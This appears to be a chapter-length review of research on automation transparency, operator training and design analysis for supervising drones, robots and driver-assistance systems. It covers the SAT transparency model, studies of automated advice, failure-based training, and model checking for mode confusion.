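Military researchers commonly use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted it from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and planned actions, level 2 covers its reasons, and level 3 covers what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. The survey drone's display might show the following when the battery runs low:

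| Level | Display |
|---|---|
| 1: what the drone is doing | Returning home. Climbing to 40 m first. |
| 2: why | Battery: 7 min left, assuming a capacity of 5,000 mAh. Trip home: 7 min, including a safety margin. |
| 3: what it expects | Landing in 5 to 6 min, with 1 to 2 min of battery left. Less if the wind picks up. |

Unlike Endsley's levels, these do not have to build on each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3. A pilot who sees that the drone is returning and will land with a minute to spare can let it continue. But if someone has fitted a smaller battery without changing the capacity setting, the level 3 forecast will still show a safe landing, because it relies on the wrong capacity. Only level 2 gives the pilot a chance to spot the mistake.

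Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency always to raise trust, because people who learn that a system is unreliable should trust it less. They expected workload to rise because operators would have more to read, and they collected ideas for graphics that would limit the increase. One is a grid of blocks that represents a full fuel tank, with colours showing how much fuel each part of the plan will use and a red line marking the reserve. A survey pilot could use it to check whether there is enough fuel to cover the last strip of field and fly home without using the reserve.

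### The Army's squad robot

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested the model with 45 college students. Each watched a simulated ground robot travel six routes with a squad of soldiers and answered questions about it. The students could not control the robot.

The 15 students in the first group saw only icons for the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical condition and communications. These icons turned from green to yellow or red. The second group also saw map zones that explained these changes, such as areas of rough ground or radio jamming. The third group saw the zones, how certain each one was, and a second set of icons showing the robot's predicted condition at the end of the route.

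On the four questions that Boyce and colleagues compared across all three groups, average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. The groups differed in a combined test, but not on any single question in follow-up comparisons. Workload scores were 38, 37 and 41 out of 100, and also did not differ significantly.

The explanations did help with one question, which asked why the robot's condition had worsened. The first group scored 31%, the second 86% and the third 79%. Boyce and colleagues left this question out of that comparison because they considered it unfair to the first group, whose display didn't contain the answer. It was an unfair test of attention, but the scores show that people can use a reason when the display includes one.

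Adding forecasts had no measurable benefit. In the third group, 12 students named the icons for the robot's current condition as a useful part of the display, and none named the forecasts. The students had no reason to look at the forecasts, because none of the eight questions was about the robot's condition at the end of the route. The result may therefore be weak evidence about forecasts in general.

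Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) later wrote in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that task performance consistently improved across their studies as systems became more transparent. The squad-robot study neither supports nor contradicts this, because participants only watched and answered questions. Boyce and colleagues thought their groups were so small that the results would serve best as a pilot study.

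### Checking a machine's advice

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have tested transparency with a decision task. On each trial, the participant sees a map with two uncrewed vehicles, such as a drone and a boat, and chooses one for a mission. The better choice depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and the screen shows how much each factor counts. Weather and other conditions along the route can change a vehicle's figures. A software aid called the Recommender suggests a vehicle, and the participant accepts the suggestion or picks the other one.

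Suppose travel time matters most. The drone would take 20 minutes and the boat 25, but a storm on the drone's route adds 10 minutes. The Recommender doesn't account for the storm and suggests the drone. A sparse display shows only how heavily the Recommender weighted travel time. A fuller display adds a bar chart of the Recommender's calculations. The drone's bar shows 20 minutes and has no storm symbol above it, so a participant who compares the chart with the map can find the mistake.

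The table shows the results of three studies that gave participants the fuller display. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared it with a medium display that already gave the Recommender's final scores. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) and Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) compared it with the sparse display.

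| Study | Participants | How often the Recommender was right | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | 193 students and local residents | 65% or 90% | More | No overall change | Faster |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | 131 students | 75% | More | No change | Faster |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 73 students in the first of two experiments | 80% | No gain | No gain | Faster |

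Participants in the 2023 and 2024 studies also rated their workload lower with the fuller display, though the reduction in 2024 was small.

An invented example shows how accuracy can rise without people catching more errors. Of 100 recommendations, 75 are right. With the sparse display, a participant accepts 60 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones, for 75 good decisions. With the fuller display, the participant accepts 68 of the right ones and still rejects 15 of the wrong ones, for 83 good decisions. The participant accepts ten wrong recommendations with either display.

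The 2024 study also found that the fuller display made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender in general. It cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues with a worse outcome, in which people rejected less of the wrong advice when given more transparency.

A likely reason is that the chart lets participants read off the Recommender's results instead of adjusting each figure for the weather in their heads. This is quicker and easier, but it replaces their own check. The chart and the advice also come from the same calculation, so they agree even when both are wrong, and participants have to go back to the map to find an error.

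People seem to use this information only when they have a reason to doubt the system. Gegoff and colleagues found that the fuller display stopped people from rejecting good advice from an unreliable Recommender, but not from accepting bad advice from a reliable one. A drone whose automatic returns have always been correct is more like the reliable Recommender.

### Evidence from other tasks

The 2025 result is unusual for this series because accuracy did not improve. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their group's experiments with the task and found that more transparency improved accuracy, sped up decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. This is useful evidence about one task, but it cannot show whether the benefit extends to others.

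According to the 2024 study, reviews covering a wider range of work show that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without requiring more time or effort. One of these is a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, which forms part of the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, an experiment in which people directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, also found better performance without slower responses or more workload. It noted that earlier research had found both slower responses and more workload.

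Studies have tested professionals less often than students. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The dissertation reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance, but not their workload.

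### Showing how sure the system is

Level 3 includes the system's confidence, which the 2024 study tested separately. About half the participants saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned in training that these terms meant 90% and 60%.

The labels had no overall benefit. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, people took longer and rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice, which roughly cancelled out the gain.

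Part of the explanation is that advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than its opposite, so the label could prompt people to check but gave them no reason to change their answer. The study contrasts this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on the aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good strategy, and some pilots did so.

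A survey pilot's choice also depends on how serious a mistake would be. If the drone has a 60% chance of reaching home, the pilot should probably land it in the field immediately, even though the return is more likely to succeed than fail. Showing the drone's confidence could therefore be more useful for a low-battery return than it was in the laboratory, if the drone estimates that confidence well.

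Chen and colleagues warn that people misread probabilities, especially extreme ones. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% cuts the expected failures from five in 100 to one in 100, though it looks small. Chen and colleagues recommend considering ranges instead, and say that people can judge relative uncertainty more easily from graphics than from numbers. The map could shade the area the drone can certainly reach and use a paler shade for the area it may reach if the wind stays light.

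### When explanations add to the workload

Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021) found in *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency* that explanations can overload people. They wanted to know how much information software acting as crew members should report to instructors who train US Navy aircrews. In their experiment, 45 people played a game in which five drones helped them find and catch fish. Two drones obeyed spoken commands, and the other three reported by voice on the size, pattern and movement of the fish.

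The groups differed in how much the drones reported. When the fishing drone could not drop its line, participants in the low-transparency group heard only "Error". Those in the medium group heard that the error concerned deployment, and those in the high group also heard the cause, such as having run out of spotted bait.

The high group had a significantly higher workload than the low group, mainly because people felt more mental effort and time pressure. Fishing accuracy and situation awareness did not differ significantly. Bond and colleagues blamed the constant stream of long messages, which participants had to follow while waiting for a gap to give a command.

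Bond and colleagues concluded that the extra information had no benefit, which may be slightly too harsh. The high group caught no wrong fish and used fewer fishing supplies than the low group. But the difference in supplies is weak evidence, because the test seems to have compared averages for the five main rounds instead of individual people. With only 14 to 16 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

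### What could reconcile the results

Extra information seems to reduce workload when it saves the operator a search or a calculation, and to increase it when the operator has to take it in while doing everything else. The Recommender's bar chart saved people from doing arithmetic. The drones' spoken reports in the fishing game gave people more to listen to, and much of it may not have affected their next command.

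Kaber's *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control* describes an experiment in which forty-eight people with no drone experience supervised a simulated drone. Each used one of three interfaces based on Mission Planner, a ground-control program for ArduPilot. The standard version displayed each reading next to its normal range. The enhanced version also put a warning icon beside abnormal readings, coloured the alarms by priority and highlighted the suggested fix.

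| Average result | Enhanced | Standard | Reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect a warning | 4.1 s | 9.8 s | 9.7 s |
| Time to fix an alarm | 3.8 s | 6.4 s | 6.6 s |
| Correct answers about the drone and mission | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| Workload score | 37 | 44 | 49 |

Kaber presents the enhanced interface as the more transparent one, but it also automated some of the work, such as measuring distances and reading coordinates. The experiment shows that the interface as a whole helped, but not how much of the benefit came from explanation.

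The medium of an explanation also matters, because people can ignore a chart until they have time for it but cannot postpone a spoken message. A spoken message can also delay their own commands if they control the system by voice.

According to Tatasciore and colleagues, more transparency does not seem to prevent the mistakes that people make with automated advice when they have a second task or too little time. Tatasciore and Loft studied the effect of time pressure directly in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Operators often face both problems during a transition, because they have to drop one task and start another quickly.

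### Always visible or on request?

Showing explanations only on request might reduce the load. Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose between the sparse and fuller displays before each mission. They chose the fuller one on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult. A larger penalty for a wrong choice did not change how often they asked for it.

This freedom did not improve their accuracy, perhaps because they were poor judges of when they needed help. The experiment made asking easy, since the extra information appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen. Operators with slower or more crowded displays would probably ask less often.

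Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with more favourable results. Participants who requested information as they needed it made faster decisions than those who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, and were about equally accurate. They requested the fuller information on 68% of trials. They may have been faster only because they had fewer steps to complete.

Explanations on request can fail when the autonomy level changes, because a pilot who hasn't noticed that the drone has turned for home will not ask why. It therefore makes sense to always show the current action and let the pilot open the details. Even then, a return based on the wrong battery capacity would look like any other, so the pilot might see no reason to check the details.

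### From accepting advice to handling a transition

In all the Recommender studies, the machine made suggestions and the person decided, so the autonomy level never changed. The studies are still somewhat relevant to transitions because a low-battery return resembles advice with a time limit. The pilot accepts the return by doing nothing and rejects it by cancelling.

If the results apply here, a fuller display would lead pilots to cancel fewer returns that the drone needs. This would reduce one of the characteristic errors, intervening when nothing is wrong. But it would not help pilots catch more bad returns, such as one that begins with a climb into a power line.

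The comparison has limits. Participants in the Recommender studies knew a decision was coming and had up to 60 seconds to make it in the 2023 study and up to 25 in the 2024 study. The Watchkeeper pilot who cut the engine during a go-around had very little time, and even a perfect explanation is little use to someone without time to read it. The experiments also had no equivalent of a throttle in the wrong position, so they cannot show whether someone who understands a transition will handle the controls correctly.

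A few studies came closer to testing operator errors when the autonomy level changes. Kaber measured how quickly people noticed and fixed abnormal conditions, but the autonomy level stayed the same. Boyce and colleagues asked participants when the robot's condition had last changed. The three groups scored 60%, 63% and 64%, with no reliable difference between them.

Of the experiments discussed so far, only Vogl and colleagues' study of Army aviators and Ruan and colleagues' robot search varied the information on the display while the autonomy level changed. Neither isolates the effect of explanation, because the aviators' fuller display also gave them some control over the system's decisions, and the robot operators' display came with an alert sound.

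## Which training reduces these errors?

A pilot who has no time to read a display must already know what the controls will do, and that takes training. The table lists four kinds of training and what each should correct.

| Training | Example for the survey drone | What it should repair |
|---|---|---|
| Operating recipes | "To stop the mission, push the stick quickly" | Not knowing which control to use |
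| An explained model of the modes | What makes the drone leave Mission, and what it does next | Confusion after an automatic change or an unexpected response |
| Practice at transitions | Taking over by hand in a simulator, many times | Slow or clumsy takeovers |
| Exposure to failures | A flight on which the low-battery return doesn't come | Checking the automation too little |

### Recipes and explanations

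Fixed recipes of steps are quick to teach, and the airline pilots whom Sarter and Woods studied had learned their system largely that way. But a recipe only works when the situation matches it. If a drone drops from Position to Altitude mode, a pilot who has memorised only how to start a mission and how to land will not know what to do, because neither recipe covers correcting for wind.

Teaching people how a system works does not reliably make them better at using it. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) ran two experiments with 60 people each for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, and reported them in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance*. Everyone in the first experiment learned what several driver-assistance features did, how to switch them on and off, and where they worked badly, such as in poor weather. One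 group also answered questions and got feedback, and another had an extra lesson about distraction and excessive trust. In the second experiment, people learned from a video or in a real car, and either watched a demonstration or practised. Afterwards they all drove a simulator through situations the features could not handle reliably.

Every type of training improved the drivers' knowledge. Feedback produced the largest gains, and lessons in the car worked better than videos. But no type led to significantly better decisions about switching the features off when they would not work reliably. Some groups reacted faster or steered better in some comparisons, but there was no consistent pattern.

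Every participant received some training, so the experiments compared types of training and cannot show that training in general was useless. With about 15 to 20 people per group, they could also have missed a moderate benefit. Still, Sarter and Woods found the same gap between knowledge and action in some of the pilots they studied.

Training that emphasizes a system's abilities can make people overconfident. Autonomous Vehicle International describes a study in which 90 people drove the same car. Half heard that its assistance system was called "AutonoDrive" and got upbeat training about its abilities. The others heard "DriveAssist" and learned more about its limits and their own responsibility. The AutonoDrive group was more confident afterward, and some of them expected too much of the system. The groups differed in both the name and the training, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

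### Teaching people how they fail as monitors

Casner and Hutchins argued in 2019 that drivers need to learn about themselves as well as about the car. They based this on the history of airlines. Airlines first responded to pilots' trouble with automation by making the manuals longer, and later also taught pilots how their attention drifts when a machine is flying and how their job has changed. American airline crashes became rarer during the period of this later training, after years in which new warning systems and autopilots had brought no obvious drop.

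On this view, a driver should know three things that a list of the car's limits leaves out: vigilance fades within about 20 minutes, people start to rely on an alarm instead of looking, and they overestimate how quickly they can take over.

The weakest step in Casner and Hutchins's argument is crediting training for the fall in airline crashes, since airlines made other changes too. Unlike most drivers, pilots also work with a colleague and return for regular checks. Casner and Hutchins concede that reminding drivers about the limits of their attention has a poor record.

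Researchers have only partly tested the argument. The extra lesson in Zhang, Kim and Brennan's first experiment came close to testing it and did not improve decisions. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, had more success with a related idea. Her survey had found that among drivers with experience of these systems, knowing more about the systems' limits made no significant difference to how much they trusted them or intended to rely on them. She therefore made two eight-minute lessons, one about the systems' limitations and one about the driver's responsibility.

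Forty people then drove a simulator with automatic speed control and lane keeping. Thirteen had watched the limitations video, 13 the responsibility video, and 14 neither. All had a word-matching task on a tablet, which gave them a reason to look away from the road, and a monitor that warned them when they looked away too long. Each driver met eight events, such as a car pulling out to pass a slow lorry. In half of these events, the automatic braking was too weak to avoid a crash.

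Drivers who had watched the responsibility video took fewer long looks at the tablet and took over sooner when a conflict developed. The limitations video had neither benefit. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), a journal article on the experiment, reports that training helped more with the events it had covered. According to the article's abstract, untrained drivers took over faster than those who had learned about limitations. Perhaps learning about specific limitations leads people to assume that the system can handle everything else, though the experiment did not test this.

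The responsibility video explained that drivers were in charge and what misuse could lead to. This message is only one part of what Casner and Hutchins proposed, and it may have worked by making people more careful rather than by teaching them how attention fails. The groups were small, and everyone drove soon after the lesson.

In an earlier online study, *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) compared the two approaches and found no difference in what people knew or in how much they said they would rely on the systems. Both lessons did, however, lower trust in situations where the systems might fail.

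### Practice at transitions

Drivers in simulators take over about one second faster the second time, so even one rehearsal seems to help. In *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020), the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, welcomed a report that drivers can be trained to handle a takeover safely. It is less clear how much practice they need.

Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, measured learning effects with a simulated search robot that had the same two autonomy levels as in Chiou's mixed-initiative experiments. Ten operators decided alone when to switch levels, while another ten shared the decision with software. To finish training, each operator had to complete an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision, while coping with sensor noise and a distracting puzzle.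 This took 20 to 25 minutes. Each operator then did the same mission five times.

| Who could switch levels | First mission | Fifth mission | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 290.8 s | 280.1 s | 273 s |
| Operator or software | 291.5 s | 281.6 s | 272 s |

After about 75 minutes, the operators had closed 50–60% of the gap to the expert and showed no sign that they had stopped improving. The differences between them also shrank, which suggests that the slowest gained most. Passing the test therefore showed only that they could operate the robot, not that they had finished learning. Chiou and colleagues suggest that trainers track performance and continue practice until it levels off.

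The route was the same every time, so some of the improvement probably came from knowing the building. The expert was one of the experimenters and drove only one mission of each type. The experiment also provides less evidence about transitions than about driving. Operators who shared the decision with software switched less often by the fifth mission, but only a one-sided statistical test found the change significant, and the other group showed no reliable change. From the study, Chiou and colleagues concluded that practice had produced part of the advantage they had earlier found for mixed initiative.

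Surprise was also missing, because the operators knew that noise and puzzles would come, though not when. This is hard to avoid, since trainers usually have to tell people about an event they want them to practise for, and even without a warning, the event is no longer a surprise in the second rehearsal.

Practice in switching autonomy levels cannot help an operator who refuses to switch. Ruan and colleagues trained all 16 of their robot operators in both autonomy levels and in when to switch, using a standard procedure. One operator never used the autonomous mode and said she had "zero trust in any robot system". The researchers excluded her from the analysis, but an employer might have to decide whether she needs more training or a different job.

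### Meeting a failure in training

The clearest benefit comes from experiments in which trainees saw the automation fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and analysed results from 23. A software aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students practised without the aid on one day and with it on another. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during practice.

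In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault before the system reached a critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The second group had also checked more often while everything seemed normal, making about 19 requests for information a minute compared with 14 in the first group.

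When the aid missed another fault later in the same test, the gap almost disappeared, at 22% and 18%. By then, the first group had also experienced a miss, which had taught them about as much as the training had taught the others. The training therefore mattered for the first failure, which might destroy a survey drone.

The benefit did not spread to other kinds of failure. At the end of the test, the aid named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students accepted its diagnosis, with almost no difference between groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. Students who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system more when the aid reported nothing. A survey pilot who has practised only with low-battery returns that fail to start may therefore still accept a return that starts for the wrong reason.

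Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar task with 88 students to study how long the effect lasts. For half the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before another wrong one at the end.

Only two of the 44 students who had experienced the early failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. Among students who worked for two hours, those who had experienced the early failure checked more thoroughly throughout, looking at 97% of the relevant readings while the others looked at 92%. The early-failure group's trust in the aid fell sharply and then slowly rose again, but they did not check less as it rose.

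Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw. A trainer who only counts how often people check would have passed all five. This fits the conclusion of a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training and instructions cannot prevent people from relying too much on a machine's advice. However, the experiments show that training can make such errors less common, at least for a few hours among students.

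### Crews of uncrewed vehicles

Research on drone crews and military teams offers more proposals for what to teach than tests of whether the training works. *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (Anania, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) is an untested proposal for US Navy crews that concentrates on three subjects: communicating with the machine, judging how far to trust it, and deciding when to take on work or hand it over. It recommends that crews both learn how the system works and use it, because people often fail to apply classroom knowledge in the aircraft.

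They also report that armed forces often acquire uncrewed systems before anyone has fully worked out how to use them in operations. Instructors then have to prepare crews for a job that nobody has yet defined, and the crews may find new uses for the systems that the training never covered.

Operators who move between vehicles have another difficulty, as the Nogales pilot did when he changed from one Predator to another. In *Operational Field Study*, Thirtyacre, Cerreta and colleagues compared small drones with small underwater vehicles during real deployments between July and October 2024. They concluded that one person could learn to operate both, and that similar controls and standard training would make this easier. But the two jobs differ in ways that matter at a transition. A drone pilot deals with wind and uses satellite positioning, while an underwater pilot deals with currents and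 a tether and navigates by video. The study was qualitative and did not measure whether pilots trained on both made more mode errors.

### A training block for the survey drone

The following block is an invented example that applies these findings to survey pilots. It takes about half a day in a simulator.

The training begins with the rules of each mode. The pilot predicts what the drone will do when they let go of the sticks, what will end the mode, and which mode comes next. The simulator then shows the answer. For example, the trainer might ask what happens if satellite positioning fails in Position mode, and then what happens if it fails during a mission.

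Next, pilots practice silent transitions, in which the simulator sometimes changes mode without a sound while they supervise a survey and answer calls from the landowner. The chance of a change is 10% in each minute, because pilots would learn to wait for a change that happened exactly once per flight. A ten-minute flight has one change on average, but about 35% of flights have none (0.9¹⁰), and a pilot who has waited nine minutes has no more reason to expect a change than at the start.

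On some training flights, the low-battery return never starts. On others, it starts too early because someone has entered the wrong battery capacity, and the pilot has to find the mistake. Most returns should be correct and begin with the normal climb. Otherwise pilots could learn to cancel every return, including the correct ones.

The pilot then practises takeovers with mismatched controls. The throttle stick starts at zero, or one stick is off to the side, and the pilot has to notice and centre the sticks before switching to a hand-flown mode. The first attempts start high enough for the pilot to see the drone drop and recover it. Later ones start at 20 metres, where the pilot has no time to recover it.

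During the flights, the simulator occasionally prompts the pilot to name the current mode. In the debrief, the trainer compares the answers with the log. If the drone entered Altitude mode at 4:10 and the pilot still answered "Position" at 5:00, the pilot had the wrong mode in mind for at least 50 seconds. Without this comparison, a pilot who missed a harmless mode change might conclude that checking was unnecessary. As a similar precaution, Bahner and colleagues gave students feedback after every 20 minutes of practice on the faults they had detected. The prompts must be rare because they also remind pilots to look at the mode label.

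The training block ends with a repeat after six months. The repeat starts with a test flight before any revision, so the trainer can see what the pilot has forgotten.

| Part | What rests on evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with predictions | Feedback improved car drivers' knowledge more than other lessons did | That pilots will act on the knowledge |
| Silent transitions and failures | Students who had met a failure caught more failures of the same kind | That this also works for mode changes and for drone pilots |
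| Mismatched controls | Accidents show that the hazard is real | That practice prevents the error |
| Debrief from the log | Successful failure training included feedback | That comparing answers with the log adds to the benefit |
| Repeat | Practice improves performance | The interval of six months |

### How long the training lasts

The interval is a guess because these experiments were short. Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the same day the students trained with the aid, and Reichenbach and colleagues followed theirs for two hours. DeGuzman followed up with her online participants after several weeks and found no significant change in their trust or in how they said they would rely on the system. But people can remember what to do in a takeover long after they have lost the skill to do it.

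A drone company could find a better training interval by testing one group of pilots after two months and another after six. Testing the same pilots both times would skew the second result, because the first test gives them practice.

### When an update makes a lesson false

Training can also become outdated when the software changes, even if the pilot remembers it perfectly. A pilot who has practised the slow, firm push that older versions of PX4 accepted will probably use it again in an emergency, but a drone running the current version will keep flying autonomously. A pilot with less practice might try something else sooner.

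Anania and colleagues expect crews to need further training as automated capabilities grow. For the survey drone, this could mean listing every rule the block teaches and checking the list against the notes for each software release. Reading about a changed rule is unlikely to be enough. The pilot should try the old action in the simulator, see that it no longer works, and practise the new one. If an update has retrained an image recogniser, there may be no rule change to list, so the trainer would have to rerun the flights and look for differences.

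This training depends on somebody being responsible for it, and private drivers, unlike pilots, seldom have such a person. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) notes that most drivers get little or no training in these systems. Steve Gooding, director of the RAC Foundation, expected that making training happen would be harder than designing it, and doubted that many people read a new car's manual.

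A car buyer could realistically watch an eight-minute video, but not spend half a day in a simulator. DeGuzman suggests adding reminders over time, because drivers forget what they have seen and tend to trust a system more as it keeps working. The car could show a reminder after an update that changes how the driver takes over, preferably before the next trip.

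## How can these errors be found before a system is fielded?

If designers find the causes of these errors early enough, they can remove some of them instead of training operators to work around them. Analyzing a written description of the machine and of what its operator expects can cover sequences of events that rarely happen. Trials in which people use a simulator or prototype complement this analysis because they can reveal misunderstandings that no analyst thought of.

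### A cruise control with five levels

Analysis can be as simple as a table on paper. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) examines an incident that happened to Degani. Driving in slow traffic on a rainy night, he set his cruise control to 40 mph. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten the cruise control, and nothing in the car showed that it was engaged. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting the car to keep slowing down. The cruise control took over again just below 40 mph, and he lost control of the car as it entered an empty intersection.

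| Level | Cruise control | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls the speed |
| 2 | On, with no speed stored | Controls the speed |
| 3 | On, with a speed stored, but disengaged by the brake | Controls the speed |
| 4 | Engaged | Overrides it with the accelerator |
| 5 | Engaged and holding the speed | Does nothing |

The switches look the same at levels 2 and 4. If the driver releases the accelerator, the car keeps slowing down at level 2, but at level 4 it slows to the stored speed and then moves to level 5 by itself. Even a driver who knew the whole table could not tell which would happen without remembering what he had done ten miles earlier. Andre and Degani's standard is that the driver should be able to predict the car's next behaviour from the display alone.

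The same check can test a remedy. A light that comes on when the cruise control is engaged would distinguish level 2 from level 4. But levels 2 and 3 would still look alike, and the "resume" button restores a stored speed only at level 3. Displaying the stored speed would distinguish levels 2 and 3, but without the light, levels 3 and 4 would look alike, so the driver needs both the light and the speed display.

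### Letting a program search

Five levels are few enough to check by hand. For larger systems, engineers can use *model checking*, in which a program checks every state that a set of rules can reach and reports any that break a given condition. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies this method to an incident from a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews.

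One crew was climbing to 5,000 feet in an MD-88 airliner. Dialling in that altitude had armed the autopilot's capture function, which ends the climb there. As the aircraft came close, the autopilot switched to a mode that levels off smoothly, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. That put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb, with nothing armed to end it. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500.

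Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, one for which of four modes it was in and one for whether the capture function was armed. His rules covered what each button did and what happened when the aircraft neared and reached the chosen altitude. He left out the actual altitudes and speeds. A third variable represented the pilot's belief about whether the climb would stop at the chosen altitude. The imagined pilot thought the capture function, once armed, stayed armed until the aircraft reached that altitude or the pilot switched it off. The program searched for any sequence of events after which the pilot's belief about the climb was wrong.

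The search found one such error in 0.24 seconds on a computer from the late 1990s. In it, the pilot arms the capture function, the aircraft nears the target altitude, and the pilot selects a climb mode, as in the real incident. Rushby then changed the rules and ran the search again after each change.

| Run | Change to the autopilot | Mismatch found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Selecting a climb mode while levelling off removes the limit on the climb |
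| 2 | The capture function stays armed until the autopilot holds an altitude | A pilot who pauses the climb partway loses the limit without knowing |
| 3 | Pausing partway no longer disarms the capture function | A pilot presses the capture button to cancel while levelling off, but the aircraft levels off anyway |
| 4 | The button has no effect while levelling off | None |

The repair used in the second run came from Leveson and Palmer, who had analysed the same incident by hand. They had warned that it might interfere with other functions but had not reported this mismatch.

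No run took longer than a quarter of a second, and each revision took minutes. Rushby's models had only 7 to 14 states, but he noted that such programs routinely handle tens of millions. Most of the work is in writing the description, which a manufacturer may already have for other purposes. Rushby did not know whether his rules matched the real autopilot, so his results demonstrate the method but should not count as findings about the MD-88.

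### What the search takes for granted

The main weakness is that somebody has to guess what the operator believes, so finding no error means only that the design agrees with one assumed operator. In his fourth run, for example, Rushby made the button ineffective during levelling off and wrote the rule so that pressing it did not change the imagined pilot's belief either. A real pilot who pressed it and assumed that it had worked would still be surprised.

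Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot, whose belief could flip at any moment. The mismatches that mattered disappeared once he added a light showing whether the capture function was armed and assumed that the pilot checked it before every action. But the 747 pilots in Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens's experiment often did not look at the mode label even after changing the mode themselves.

Analysts can improve their guesses about what an operator believes. Rushby suggested writing those beliefs as a set of rules, based on either the training manual or the operator's previous aircraft, and comparing them with the machine. For the Nogales pilot, using the rules of his earlier Predator could have drawn attention to a lever that aircraft did not have. Analysts could also test several wrong beliefs, such as that a drone's pause button always means "hover". As Rushby acknowledged, these methods do not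 cover an operator who knows the rule but fails to recall it in time.

Learned components are also difficult to check because they have no short list of states. An analyst can represent an image recogniser with a rule that lets it miss an object at any moment. The search can then show what a miss could lead to, such as a landing with no warning to the pilot, but not which scenes cause a miss or how often. If a language model writes the drone's plan, it also has too many possible outputs to list. The search can still cover the fixed rules around the model, such as which plans the drone must reject.

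A search also ignores timing unless the analyst adds it. In the MD-88, the captain acted a tenth of a second after the mode change, and a search that ignores timing cannot show how likely such a coincidence is. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with a simulation of pilots and aircraft over time to find such surprises early in design.

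### Hazard analysis for small drones

Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems*, applied this method to small drones that fly themselves under a person's supervision. They drew hazard trees that identify the mission modes, the points where a person interacts with the drone, and the factors that could make things go wrong. They compared the trees with incidents reported by regulators and the media, and asked six experts to use them on new scenarios. The trees covered a wide variety of uses and helped the experts think of hazards, but this does not show that drones designed using the trees have fewer accidents.

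*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies a method called STPA to a fleet with one supervisor. For each command, the analyst asks how harm could result from giving it, not giving it, giving it too early or too late, or stopping it too soon. The paper's examples concern an operator who approves or rejects the automation's plans. For instance, approving a sound plan after the weather has changed would be acting too late.

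Neither analysis runs the software, whereas Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2023), in *HIFuzz*, tested their own drone system by feeding it human mistakes. In one of their 2023 test flights, a drone had crossed its geofence and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The pilot had not set what the drone should do if it crossed the geofence, and had left the throttle slightly above neutral.

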